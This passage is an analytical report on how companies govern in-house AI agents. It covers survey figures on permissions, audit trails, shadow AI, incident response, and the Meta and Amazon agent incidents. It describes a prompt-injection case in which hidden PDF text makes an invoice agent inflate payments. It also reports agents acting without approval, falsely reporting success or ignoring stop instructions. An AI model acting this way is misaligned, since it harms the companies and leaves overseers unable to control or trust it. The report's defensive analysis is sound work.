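An earlier EY survey (2025) comes closest to covering companies that build their own agents. It covered "citizen developers", employees who develop or deploy agents on their own. Two-thirds of companies allowed this in some form, and 60% of those had formal, organisation-wide policies for it. But these figures include employees who only switch on an agent someone else made, and they leave out agents that professional developers build. The percentages below all cover a mix of in-house and bought systems.

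Some of the surveys are too small to be precise. Even a random sample of 202 respondents would have a margin of error of almost seven percentage points. Okta's results by country are even less reliable. It reports that only 12% of American security chiefs, or about five of roughly 43 respondents, feel fully aligned with their boards on AI risk.

### Testing before release

The surveys are weakest on testing. Most of their figures cover whether a company went through its approval process, not whether it tested an agent on cases with known answers.

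Companies seem to skip their governance processes when they are in a hurry. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of decision-makers in EY's September survey knew that their company had bypassed these processes to deploy AI faster. In the October survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Neither figure shows how often this happens, because a company that bypassed its process once, for a meeting summariser, counts the same as one that does so every month.

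IBM asked executives what they do when they want to deploy AI faster than their governance allows. A third said they wait until governance is ready, while 56% said they proceed within agreed risk limits. Proceeding can be reasonable if the limits are enforced. For example, the manufacturer could run its invoice agent in read-only mode while the finance policy was still in draft, and nobody would lose money.

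Neely reports that 92% of the companies in EY's survey that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. There are reasons for caution: EY sells such reviews, companies may send their riskiest systems for review, and the problems could range from a missing document to an agent that can send payments to anyone. Even so, the figure suggests that a company that has never reviewed its agents probably has problems it doesn't know about.

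### Permissions

In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents access on the principle of least privilege. At least 61% were therefore confident without following the practice that would justify their confidence. Some of them may be right, since an agent can happen to have narrow access, but they have less reason to be sure.

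Only 34.2% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it acted. Others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or access that the agent had inherited. If the manufacturer gave its invoice agent access to a second ledger for a project in January and reviewed permissions only once a year, the agent could still be reading that ledger in December.

EMA also found that companies had discontinued or indefinitely paused about 30% of their agent pilots. Many companies had not cleaned up afterwards, so agents that nobody uses may still have working credentials for live systems.

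Christopher Steffen, who wrote EMA's report, distinguished between "what's written down and what's enforced", and the clearest evidence of that gap comes from the responses to EMA's question about identities. EMA found that 54.5% of companies required every agent to have its own identity and enforced the rule, while 32.2% required it but didn't enforce it consistently. The second group made up more than a third of the companies that had the rule.

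Okta found that 21% of organisations used shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions for their agents. EMA's figure for agents that share or inherit credentials was 3%. Okta's figure is probably higher because it also included service accounts with broad permissions, even if only one agent used them.

Outsourcing Today reports that 87% of companies in EY's 2025 survey had policies limiting what agents could do. But in another survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance ran for the security company Token Security, only 11% of respondents said their company automatically blocked actions outside an agent's scope. Another 38% said their company required human approval for such actions, and 24% said it required a log entry. Approval can also stop an action, but Yan's and Anthropic's experiments showed that people often approve things they shouldn't.

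Most respondents to the October survey agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they named their two main controls, about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Human oversight, containment from outside the AI, and guardrails (instructions and constraints built into the AI itself) ranked near the top.

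This result is less damning than it looks, because respondents could name only two controls and a company with a good allow-list might have ranked it third. The options also overlap. The manufacturer's payment system enforces an explicit limit when it blocks an account that isn't on file, but someone could reasonably call that containment. The popularity of guardrails is more worrying, since an agent can fail to follow its instructions.

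Raghu Nandakumara, the Illumio executive, blames the effort of limiting an agent's access. It is hard to define what access a new agent needs, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Companies plan to tighten the agent's access once they understand it better, but rarely do. Starting an agent with no access avoids this, because developers have to find out what it needs before anyone depends on it.

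### Monitoring

In the October survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore claimed the first ability but not the second.

Both answers can be honest. A screen showing that the invoice agent opened the ledger 100 times today gives the manufacturer visibility, but auditing every action requires a full log that would also show how the agent handled each invoice.

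EMA's results suggest that about half is a better estimate than 84% for the share of companies with good audit trails. Just over 46% of its respondents couldn't easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, which leaves about 54% who presumably could. And 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents, so some companies with good trails may have them only for the agents they know about.

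Okta found that 47% of security executives were confident they could identify all their agents, 46% that they could control what agents access, and 45% that they could authorise individual actions. Counting only those who "strongly agree" puts all three figures below 30%. In a survey for the identity company Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls.

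The lowest figure comes from the newest survey, of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports that only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all of their agents. A low figure is unsurprising because a company had to have all three to count, but it is more concerning given that 41% in the same survey let agents make or approve material business decisions.

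### Incident plans

Most large companies have some kind of plan for handling incidents. In EY's 2025 survey, 80% had procedures for escalating an incident if an agent behaved unexpectedly. That figure is plausible for large companies given DSIT's data on cyber security in general, in which 76% of UK businesses with at least 250 employees had a formal incident response plan, compared with 25% of all UK businesses.

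More than half of companies say they would need hours to respond to a problem with an agent. In EMA's survey, 32.2% said they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% said they would need hours and manual work. When Okta asked how fast companies could revoke an agent's access after a breach, 26% said minutes and 55% said hours. Another 5% said they couldn't identify or stop a rogue agent at all.

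Whether taking hours to suspend an agent is too slow depends on what the agent can do. The manufacturer holds approved payments until 16:00, so if it notices a problem at 11:00 and takes two hours to suspend the agent, it can still cancel the day's payments. An agent that can delete customer records could do most of its damage in the first minute.

These answers are respondents' estimates of how they would perform, and they don't show how many companies have held a drill. A company may answer "minutes" because it has a button, even if it has never tried using it.

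Okta defined its "advanced" identity governance group as companies with automated, real-time access controls, and half of them could revoke access within minutes. Okta argues from this that companies with better governance respond faster, but companies with automated controls would be expected to revoke access quickly. The result isn't evidence that buying more identity software reduces harm.

### Named owners

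In IBM's survey, 98% of companies had formal responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a dedicated board committee. DSIT found that 68% of large UK businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, a much older concern. The organisations IBM surveyed were larger, which may explain some of the gap, but a board that discusses AI risk twice a year might also have counted as responsible for it.

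IBM then asked which role was responsible when an agent causes harm. Only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. IBM rightly presents this as a lack of consensus, but each company may still be clear about who is responsible. For example, the head of accounts payable might answer for the agent at one company and the head of logistics at another. If business managers were responsible for their own agents, the answers would be spread out in this way.

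Other results are better evidence of confusion. Pogorelec reports that 37% of managers in the Vanson Bourne survey said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. Okta found that 20% of organisations left agents to be managed ad hoc by whichever team had deployed them. In a June IBM survey, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were held accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control, an arrangement Jarmak considers unfair.

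An owner also needs the power to stop the agent. According to State of AI, a website that summarises AI research, EY found in March 2026 that half of companies' AI governance leaders had full authority to halt a project, while 42% needed the board or chief executive to step in. Waiting for the chief executive is tolerable when a project is still in planning, but not when an agent is sending money to the wrong accounts.

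Nandakumara would make the business leader who approved an agent responsible for its results, and the security chief responsible for what it can access and how quickly someone can stop it. He warns that security staff end up responsible for business decisions when nobody else is named as responsible. The manufacturer divides the work similarly between its head of accounts payable and its security team.

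### Why incident shares differ so much

The share of companies reporting trouble with AI runs from 29% to 88%. Most of the difference comes from what the surveys counted.

| What counted | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-related incident that reached the board or top executives | 80% | IBM |
| An AI-related security issue or warning sign | 75% | October survey (Zorz) |
| An agent acting outside its intended scope, including near misses | 65% | EMA (Mascellino) |
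| An agent exceeding its intended permissions | 53% | Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity |
| A security incident involving an agent | 47% | Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity |
| An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% | EY, September (Neely) |
| An agent acting outside its intended scope, with measurable impact | 29% | EMA (Mascellino) |

EMA's 65% combines the 29% of companies that suffered measurable impact with the 35.6% that caught a near miss. If the manufacturer's clerk stopped a payment to the wrong supplier, EMA could count that in the 65%, even though nobody lost anything and it wouldn't be an agent incident as defined earlier. Zenity gives the example of a procurement agent that was supposed to research vendors but sent one of them a real request for a quote. The company should fix that, but it is much less serious than a data breach.

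The October survey's 75% figure includes warning signs. About a quarter of respondents reported each of three actual failures of control: an agent connecting to a system without security approval, reaching data it shouldn't have seen, and starting an action nobody had approved.

The two figures that count only companies that reported harm, 29% and 36%, are fairly close. This may be partly chance, since each survey had only 202 respondents and EY's figure covers all AI. But they suggest that around a third is a better guess than three-quarters for the share of large companies that AI has noticeably harmed.

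The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that 43% of UK businesses identified a cyber breach or attack in the past year, mostly phishing emails. Only 19% of those businesses, or about 8% of all businesses, had any negative outcome.

These surveys count companies with at least one incident, so their results also depend on how many agents each company runs. If a company has one agent with a 2% chance of exceeding its scope in a year, the company has a 2% chance of answering yes. If it has 50 such agents and they fail independently, its chance is about 64%, even though each agent is just as reliable. A rising share of companies with incidents could therefore mean only that companies are running more agents.

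The results also depend on who answers. Of the companies in EY's September survey, 91% were piloting or deploying agents, whereas only 21% of businesses in DSIT's survey had adopted any AI tools. Most of DSIT's businesses therefore had no agents that could cause an incident. Among EY's billion-dollar companies, 98% had an AI governance policy, whereas AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* reports 43% in a PEX Network survey of more than 200 professionals.

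Surveys by the same organisation can produce quite different results. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity found that 47% of respondents had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In its online survey of 418 respondents for Token Security in January 2026, the figure was nearly two-thirds, according to The Paypers. With samples of this size, chance could explain only about seven points of the 18-point gap, so the rest must come from differences in question wording or recruitment.

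The highest figure, 88%, is the hardest to use. It comes from a headline about security incidents with agents on Claw Times, an automated news site, which credited it to VentureBeat. Without the survey question and sample, it is unclear whether the figure measures breaches, suspicions or something else, so it shouldn't be compared with the other figures.

Survey sponsors have a reason to prefer broad definitions. A company that sells controls for agents gets more attention by reporting "65% of enterprises" than by reporting 29%, and journalists tend to put the larger number in the headline.

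### How a figure changes when people retell it

EMA's results can also be misread. Mascellino reports that agents had acted out of scope at 65% of companies, "with 29% reporting measurable organizational impact". The 29% must be a share of all 202 companies (about 59 of them), not just the 65%, because 29% and the 35.6% with near misses add up to about 65%.

SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* gives the same numbers but introduces them with "Of those", which makes the 29% a share of the 65%. That would be about 19% of companies, or 38 of them, so the wording cuts the number of harmed companies by a third. This mistake makes the problem look smaller, so the sponsor's interest can't explain it. The summary was probably written in a hurry.

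Organisations sometimes change the meaning of their own survey results when they describe them. Deloitte found that 21% of respondents said they had a mature governance model for agents. A few sentences later, it says that about 80% lack mature governance capabilities "such as" clear boundaries, real-time monitoring and audit trails. A reader could easily conclude that 80% have no audit trails, when those respondents had only not described their governance as mature.

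DSIT made a smaller error in its main report, which describes the 38% who said their business "may implement" AI security practices in the next 12 months as "planning to" do so. Interviewers had read out the answer with the words "may implement". Readers who count this group as committed will expect more progress by next year than their answer supports.

State of AI also wrongly treats a figure from EY's March survey as a lower bound. EY reported that 45% of technology executives had a "confirmed or suspected" leak of sensitive data through unauthorised AI tools. The true share could be higher, because companies miss some leaks, or lower, because some suspected leaks will turn out not to have happened.

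### How far to trust the surveys

The main argument for taking these surveys seriously is that sponsors with different products keep getting results that point in the same direction. Dataconomy reports on a survey of 235 security leaders by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, an identity software company. AI tools had access to core business systems in 71% of the leaders' organisations, but only 16% governed that access effectively. Lagonsin (2026), in *Rubrik survey warns of AI agents outpacing security*, reports that Rubrik, a data security company, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and 86% expected agents to outpace their company's guardrails within a year.

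The agreement among these surveys is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of the sponsors benefit from the conclusion that companies lack control over their agents. A survey that found the opposite would make poor advertising, and the sponsor might never publish it. Sponsors can also interpret almost any answer as support for that conclusion. EMA treated it as overconfidence when 94% of its respondents were confident about their agents' access, while Saviynt saw evidence of a gap when 95% of its respondents doubted they could detect or contain misuse. Both interpretations may be correct.

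DSIT's survey is the best reply to this objection because DSIT has no financial interest in the result. The survey found that only 24% of businesses using or considering AI had practices to manage the security risks. But it covers small firms and AI in general, so it supports the industry surveys' general finding that many companies lack such practices, not their figures on agents.

Defenders of the surveys can also argue that actual practices are probably worse than the results suggest, since people like to describe their own work favourably. DSIT lists this tendency among its survey's limitations. EY's 2025 survey gives some direct support because it included a test of executives' knowledge, and executives who can't identify the right control can't reliably report whether their company has it. On average, only 12% correctly identified the right controls for five AI risks. Chief risk officers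 did slightly worse, at 11%.

Security staff have a reason to exaggerate in the other direction, because alarming results help them get a larger budget. The survey sponsors encourage such budget requests. Okta advises security chiefs to use their company's governance maturity as the business case for more investment, and Zenity says its report gives them the data to argue for spending on agent security. The bias could therefore go either way, depending on whether the respondent is defending past decisions or asking for money.

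The most reliable results are comparisons within a single survey, because the same people answered both questions. An unrepresentative sample would distort both answers but would be less likely to create the whole gap between them. The best example is EMA's finding that 87% of companies required separate identities for agents and 54.5% enforced the rule. The October survey's gap between 84% and 49% is slightly weaker evidence because the two questions covered different things. Together, these results are good evidence that companies write rules for agents much more often than they enforce them. They don't establish how many companies do either, or whether companies control in-house agents better or worse than bought ones.

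A company can still ask itself EMA's question about audit trails. If the manufacturer's platform team needs two days and a call to a developer who left in the spring to trace one payment from three weeks ago, the manufacturer is in the worse half of EMA's sample, regardless of how it would have answered the survey.

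## What shadow AI reports show about unapproved agents

Reports on shadow AI are meant to measure the agents that survey respondents don't know about. Most of these reports put an employee who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email in the same category as one who has built an agent that changes customer orders.

### Three kinds of shadow AI

| What the employee does | Example at the manufacturer | What the AI can do to company systems |
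|---|---|---|
| Pastes company data into a public chatbot | A clerk pastes a supplier's contract into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a summary | Nothing, although the contract has left the company |
| Connects an outside agent to company accounts | A sales representative lets an agent from a start-up read and send company email | Whatever access the representative grants it |
| Builds an agent on company systems | A buyer builds an agent that reads suppliers' emails and updates delivery dates | Whatever the buyer's login allows |

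Pasting company data into an unapproved AI tool is a data leak, and the company can handle it as one. Connected and home-built agents can also change records and send messages, though only the home-built ones are in-house agents.

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports a March survey of 492 office workers, all of whom had recently used AI. About half (52%) had used an AI tool for work without approval, and over 20% of those had shared logins or passwords with an AI tool. Sharing a password is riskier with an agent than with a plain chatbot because the agent can use it to log in.

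Published figures differ in which rows of the table they cover. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines shadow AI broadly enough to include all three. The Cloud Security Alliance counts unknown agents and automated workflows. The security company Netskope mostly counts people who use personal accounts, so its figures reflect pasting more than agents.

### From a shortcut to a system nobody owns

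Suppose the buyer spends an hour every morning copying delivery dates from suppliers' emails into the ordering system. The company's office software includes a low-code tool, which lets people build automations from menus and plain-language instructions.

1. The buyer describes the job to the tool and signs in. The buyer can already read the mailbox and edit orders, so the agent can too.
2. The agent handles ten emails correctly, and the buyer stops checking.
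3. Two colleagues want the same thing. The buyer connects the agent to the team's shared mailbox, still under the buyer's own login.
4. The warehouse starts planning its shifts around the new dates, which are more up to date than the old ones. Nobody there knows that an agent enters them.
5. The buyer moves to the sales department but keeps the same login, and the agent keeps running.

Nobody ever decided to launch a piece of software, so nobody did what a launch normally requires. The head of purchasing never agreed to take responsibility for the agent, and the buyer has since moved to another job. The only test used ten emails, none of them from the supplier that writes 4 May as 05/04. When that supplier's parts fail to arrive, the ordering system's records attribute the agent's date change to the buyer. The security team has no plan for suspending the agent because it doesn't know the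 agent exists.

Companies often fail to fully retire even the agents they know about. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. Agents that never went through approval are even less likely to be retired properly.

### IBM's study of breached organisations

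The best-known figures on shadow AI come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches, which is separate from its executive survey. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out the study, and IBM pays for it and analyses the results. The 2026 edition, published in July, covers 602 organisations that had data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026.

ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) notes that Ponemon selected organisations by judgement, not at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. Ponemon's researchers think their sample leans towards organisations with more mature security. IBM also sells the kinds of products that the findings favour.

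IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) defines an AI-related breach as an attack on an AI model or application. This excludes mistakes an in-house agent makes without being attacked, such as misreading a date. ComplexDiscovery puts the share of organisations that had an AI-related breach at 21%, or about 126 organisations. Of these, 92%, or about 116, lacked proper access controls for their AI. These are basic controls, such as limiting access by job role and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

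IBM also found that 68% of organisations lacked policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. According to ComplexDiscovery, this combines 35% that had no policy and 33% that were still writing one. In 2025 the total was 63%, with 41% having no policy and 22% still writing one. The share with no policy therefore fell, but so did the share with a finished policy. The set of organisations differs each year, so the five-point change in the total may not mean much.

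Two law firms' accounts of the study differ on which organisations the 68% describes. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) applies it to organisations that had an AI-related incident, so the 68% would be about 86 organisations. Alston & Bird (2026) applies it to all the breached organisations, so it would be about 409. The second reading is almost certainly right, because IBM's 2025 report labelled the same question as covering all organisations.

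In IBM's 2025 report, 26% of organisations with an AI incident traced it to a model trained in-house and 29% to a vendor's online service. IBM also noticed similar incident rates for open-source AI and AI from outside vendors, and suggests that how a company secures its AI matters more than whether it builds or buys it. The data are too thin to settle this, because comparing the safety of each source requires knowing how many organisations used it. Most agents built in-house also run on a bought model, so they don't fit the report's "trained in-house" category.

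### What 92% does not reveal about risk

The 92% alone doesn't show that missing access controls cause most AI breaches, because that also depends on how many companies without a breach lack these controls.

In both columns below, 100 of 1,000 hypothetical companies have an AI breach in a given year, and 92 of those 100 lacked access controls.

| | Most companies lack controls | Half of companies lack controls |
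|---|---|---|
| Companies without controls | 920 | 500 |
| AI breaches among them | 92 | 92 |
| Risk without controls | 10% | 18.4% |
| Companies with controls | 80 | 500 |
| AI breaches among them | 8 | 8 |
| Risk with controls | 10% | 1.6% |

Controls make no difference in the first column, while in the second, companies without them have 11.5 times the risk of an AI breach. A researcher who interviewed only the 100 companies with an AI breach would find in both cases that 92% lacked controls.

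IBM's data allow a partial comparison. Of all 602 organisations, 40% (about 241) said they used access controls on AI models and data. Roughly 10 of these (4%) had an AI breach, compared with about 116 of the other 361 (32%).

The eightfold gap may be misleading. Organisations without an AI breach are in the sample only because they had some other breach. If organisations with good AI controls are mostly banks, which criminals attack constantly, their many other breaches would make AI breaches look rare by comparison. Hindsight also matters, since an organisation that has just had an AI breach is unlikely to call its controls "proper". Access controls are worth having for the reasons given earlier, but IBM's study can't measure how much they help.

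### The rise from 20% to 43%

According to several accounts of the 2026 study, shadow AI incidents rose from 20% to 43% in a year. The 43% figure is not in IBM's press release or its summary article, so the denominator has to come from the 2025 report and descriptions of the full 2026 report.

In 2025, 600 breached organisations answered the question "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" Of these, 20% said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure. For 2026, ComplexDiscovery gives the 43% figure as a share of the sample, and Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) gives it as a share of breached organisations. The number reporting such an incident therefore rose from about 120 of 600 organisations to about 259 of 602.

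Cybersecurity Dive (2026) changes the meaning of the 43% by describing it as the share of security incidents that involved shadow AI. IBM made a similar mistake in its 2025 report, which said such incidents "accounted for 20% of breaches". IBM (2025) then announced that one in five organisations had reported a breach "due to" shadow AI. The survey question wasn't about causes. If a clerk leaked a contract through a chatbot in May and criminals stole the customer database by phishing in September, the company would answer yes, even though shadow AI had nothing to do with the theft.

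The increase is too large to be chance if the two samples are comparable, but they may not be, because they contain different organisations. The most obvious explanation is that more employees are using AI. Better detection is less likely, since ComplexDiscovery reports that regular audits for unsanctioned AI fell from 34% to 29%. The 34% covered only the 37% of organisations that had an AI policy, so about 13% of the whole sample had a policy and ran regular audits.

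Shadow AI incidents probably became more common among breached organisations. The 43% figure covers only those organisations, not all companies, and IBM's figures don't separate agents from chatbots. Kiteworks reports that 42% of the shadow AI incidents disrupted operations. Pasting text into a chatbot seldom does that, so agents may have caused some of the disruption, but a company that shut down its systems to investigate a leak could also have reported disruption.

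### What companies find when they look

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (April 2026), the survey for Token Security described earlier, is more relevant because it covers agents. It found that 82% of organisations had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT hadn't known about. Half of those, or 41% of the total, had done so more than once.

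The places where organisations found unapproved agents suggest that many were built in-house. The Paypers lists internal automation or scripting environments (51%), language model platforms, including custom tools and plugins (47%), bought software with built-in automation (40%) and developer-built workflows (40%). The percentages overlap because organisations could find agents in more than one place.

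An agent "unknown to IT" may still have been approved. For example, the head of purchasing might have approved the buyer's agent without telling anyone else. The word "workflow" could also cover a scheduled script that makes no decisions. An organisation counted even if its only unknown agent was a forgotten meeting assistant. Token Security sells software for discovering such agents.

The Alliance contrasts the 82% with the 68% of organisations that reported high confidence in their visibility. At least half the sample must have given both answers (68 + 82 − 100 = 50). This overlap suggests overconfidence, although a security team that searches every month and finds something each time has some reason to be confident. The 18% that found nothing are harder to judge because they include any organisation that never searched.

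Although 66% of organisations had guardrails that defined their agents' boundaries, most relied on human approval or a log entry when an agent crossed them, as described earlier. Neither helps much with an agent nobody knows about. The buyer's agent would send approval requests to the buyer, and a log entry helps only if somebody can tell that an agent made it.

### What logs record and what they miss

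Unlike surveys, logs don't depend on what people know or are willing to admit. In 2026, two large technology companies published log data from their own customers.

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the 500 largest American companies had at least one active agent, based on records from two of Microsoft's low-code tools, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder. An agent counted as active if it was in production and had run by itself or dealt with a user at least once during 28 days in November 2025, so a single agent that ran once was enough for a company to count. Staff at big companies do build agents with these tools, but the records don't show whether anyone approved them.

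Microsoft also writes that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents. This figure comes from a 2025 survey of 1,725 data security leaders, not from Microsoft's logs. The respondents could report their own use or guess at their colleagues' use, but their answers don't establish how many employees in general have used such agents.

Netskope's *AI Report 2026* (2026) is based on network traffic from some of the company's customers between June 2025 and July 2026. Of the people who used AI, 56% used only applications that their organisation managed, 30% used only personal ones and 14% used both. The share who used personal applications at least some of the time, 44%, had been falling for years until around March 2026 and has since risen slightly.

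Netskope's data on agents mostly show growth. Claude Code was in use at 75% of organisations and OpenAI's Codex at 58%, up from under 1% each a year earlier. The number of people using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, rose by 250% in ten weeks. Netskope counts only connections to MCP servers on the internet, so the figures leave out an agent that reaches the company's ledger through a server inside the company's own network.

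An earlier Netskope report comes closest to counting home-built agents. In May 2025, 5.5% of organisations had users who had built agents with a framework such as LangChain and were running them on company machines. The figure is now old and includes approved agents. Netskope considers these agents the hardest kind to discover.

Log figures, like survey figures, need a denominator. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) cites Verizon's yearly breach study as finding that shadow AI detections rose fourfold in the records of software that watches for sensitive data leaving a company. In the same year, the share of employees who regularly used AI tripled from 15% to 45%. Detections would have tripled even if each user had behaved as before, so detections per user rose by only about a third.

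| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Which AI services staff really use, and how often | Use on private phones, agents that stay inside the network, whether anyone gave approval |
| Login records and low-code platform records | Which agents exist on a platform, who built them and when they last ran | Agents built elsewhere, what an agent is for, who depends on it |
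| Questionnaires | Why people avoid the official route, whether they had approval, what harm followed | Anything respondents don't know, have forgotten or prefer to hide |

The buyer's agent would be nearly invisible in network logs, which would show an employee using approved office software. In login records, its activity might look like a buyer reading email at three in the morning. The easiest place to find it is the low-code tool's list of agents, which the manufacturer can check for free.

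### Prohibition or an easy approved route

No published study compares companies that ban unapproved agents with companies that keep a registry of agents and make it easy to add one. The available evidence is mostly about chatbots.

Blocking works on particular applications, but people can switch to others. Netskope found in 2025 that organisations blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek so widely that it saw no significant use on their networks. BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025* reports Netskope data in which nine in ten organisations blocked at least one AI application, yet 47% of AI users still used personal accounts. These figures are a weak test of prohibition, since blocking one application leaves hundreds of others available.

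The evidence for offering approved tools is slightly better. Between February and May 2025, the share of people using personal AI applications fell by 12 percentage points to 60%. Netskope credits approved alternatives and pop-up messages that steered people towards them. It expected the share to drop below 40% by the end of the year, but the figure was still 44% in July 2026. Many people seem to switch when they have a good approved tool, while others keep using personal applications. Companies introduced tools, messages and blocks at around the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

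In Okta's survey, 80% of workers who used unapproved tools said their own account was easier to use, and 78% said their team considered it normal. The approval process was too slow or difficult for 57%, and the approved tools didn't meet the needs of 49%. Only 6% didn't know they needed approval, so sending everyone the policy again would achieve little. Okta concludes that the secure option has to be the easiest one. The company sells products for this, but the survey answers support its conclusion.

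The case for some prohibition is stronger for agents than for chatbots. An employee can always open a chatbot on a phone, but a home-built agent is useless without access to company systems, which the company controls. The manufacturer's platform team could configure the low-code tool to block unregistered agents from the ordering system and the ledger. A total ban would still be a mistake, because the buyer might then forward suppliers' emails to a personal account and run the agent from there.

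Microsoft describes a registry as one list of all agents, including shadow agents that the company has found, from which it can restrict or quarantine those it hasn't approved. Microsoft sells tools for this too and gives no figures on whether registries prevent incidents. A registry is also only as good as people's willingness to use it, so the effort of registering should depend on what the agent can do:

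| What the agent does | What the manufacturer asks for |
|---|---|
| Reads only what its builder may read, and only the builder uses it | A short form, after which the agent can start at once |
| Serves other people or reads personal data | A business owner, test cases and an answer within three working days |
| Changes records, sends messages outside the company or spends money | Everything the invoice agent has, including its own identity, enforced limits and human approval |

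The buyer's agent belongs in the bottom row from the first day because it edits orders. A buyer facing a six-week wait might reasonably start with a version that only drafts the new dates for a person to enter, since that version needs only the short form. Each entry should expire after, say, 90 days unless someone renews it. Under that rule, the agent would have stopped within three months of the buyer's move to sales unless someone had taken it over. The manufacturer should also let people register existing agents without punishment, because otherwise they will hide them.

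The company can estimate how many agents are missing from its registry by comparing the registry with its logs. Suppose the registry lists 60 agents and a search of the logs finds 50, of which 40 are registered. The search found 40 of the 60 registered agents, or two-thirds. If it is equally good at finding unregistered agents, the ten it found are two-thirds of all the unregistered agents, so there are about 15. The real number is probably higher, because an agent whose builder avoided the registry is likely to be harder to find in the logs.

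## Incidents at companies and how they responded

A company that finds an unregistered agent before it causes harm can simply switch it off. After an agent has caused harm, the company also has to limit the damage, find out what happened and keep it from happening again. Publicised incidents are the best evidence of how companies do this, although many of the details come from anonymous employees or from companies defending themselves.

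### The steps of incident response

Suppose hidden text in a supplier's PDF makes a manufacturer's invoice agent inflate three payment requests, and a clerk approves them all. The manufacturer has to take much the same steps as for any faulty software, but each step differs slightly for an agent.

| Step | Who acts at the manufacturer | What differs from ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The clerk, the supplier or an automatic alert | The agent may report success, and its actions come from an authorised login |
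| Stop the agent | Whoever notices first | The agent may ignore an instruction to stop, so people need a switch outside it |
| Revoke credentials | Security | The agent may have used keys that it found, not just its own |
| Preserve logs | The platform team | Running the agent again may not reproduce the fault |
| Restore systems | The owners of the ledger and the payment system | The agent's memory may need restoring too |
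| Notify those affected | The business owner, with legal staff | The agent may have harmed outsiders who haven't noticed |
| Correct | The development and platform teams | A new line in the instructions is not a dependable fix |
| Retest | The development team, with risk or audit checking | One clean run proves little |

Stopping the agent doesn't disable its keys. An attacker who has copied a key, or another program that shares it, can keep using it until the security team revokes it. The team should also replace any other key the agent could have read, such as one in a settings file on the same machine.

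The company should save the logs before anyone resets or repairs the agent. The logs need to include the text the model received, its instructions at the time, its version and anything in its memory. If an agent has inflated invoices, for example, asking it why can't replace these records. A language model will usually give a plausible explanation, but it writes it afterwards, and it may be wrong.

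People should also direct the repair themselves. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. Abdelwahab works for the hosting company Railway and gives no figures for this, but the point is a good reason not to let the invoice agent correct its own ledger entries.

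The manufacturer has to tell its bank and the supplier quickly if it hopes to recover the money. If an incident exposes personal data, EU law generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

The team should repeat the test many times with the same PDF. If the corrected agent still follows the hidden text one time in ten, it has a 90% chance of passing a single test. The team would need 29 clean runs to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%.

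### Bad advice at Meta and Amazon

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which saw an incident report and internal messages, reported that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which was wrong, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. For about two hours, engineers could access sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

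The agent needed only enough access to read a question and post a reply to cause this. Nobody had to approve the reply before colleagues could act on it. Press accounts don't describe the change the employee made. One person's mistake was enough to expose the data, so either nobody had to review the change or a reviewer missed the problem. Engadget adds that Meta's internal report mentioned further causes without specifying them.

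Meta disputes how much of this was the agent's doing. In *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, Landymore quotes a spokesperson who said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have avoided the problem by doing other checks. But posting to a forum without permission is an action, and the engineer running the agent had no chance to stop it. Labeling a post as AI-written warns readers to be careful but doesn't help them find the error.

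Meta also says that nobody mishandled user data, and Engadget cites a source who saw no evidence that anyone exploited the access. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* mentions that a security review followed. None of these accounts explains who noticed the exposure or what Meta changed afterwards, so outsiders can't judge the response.

Amazon's retail business had a similar problem the same month. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. One kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours.

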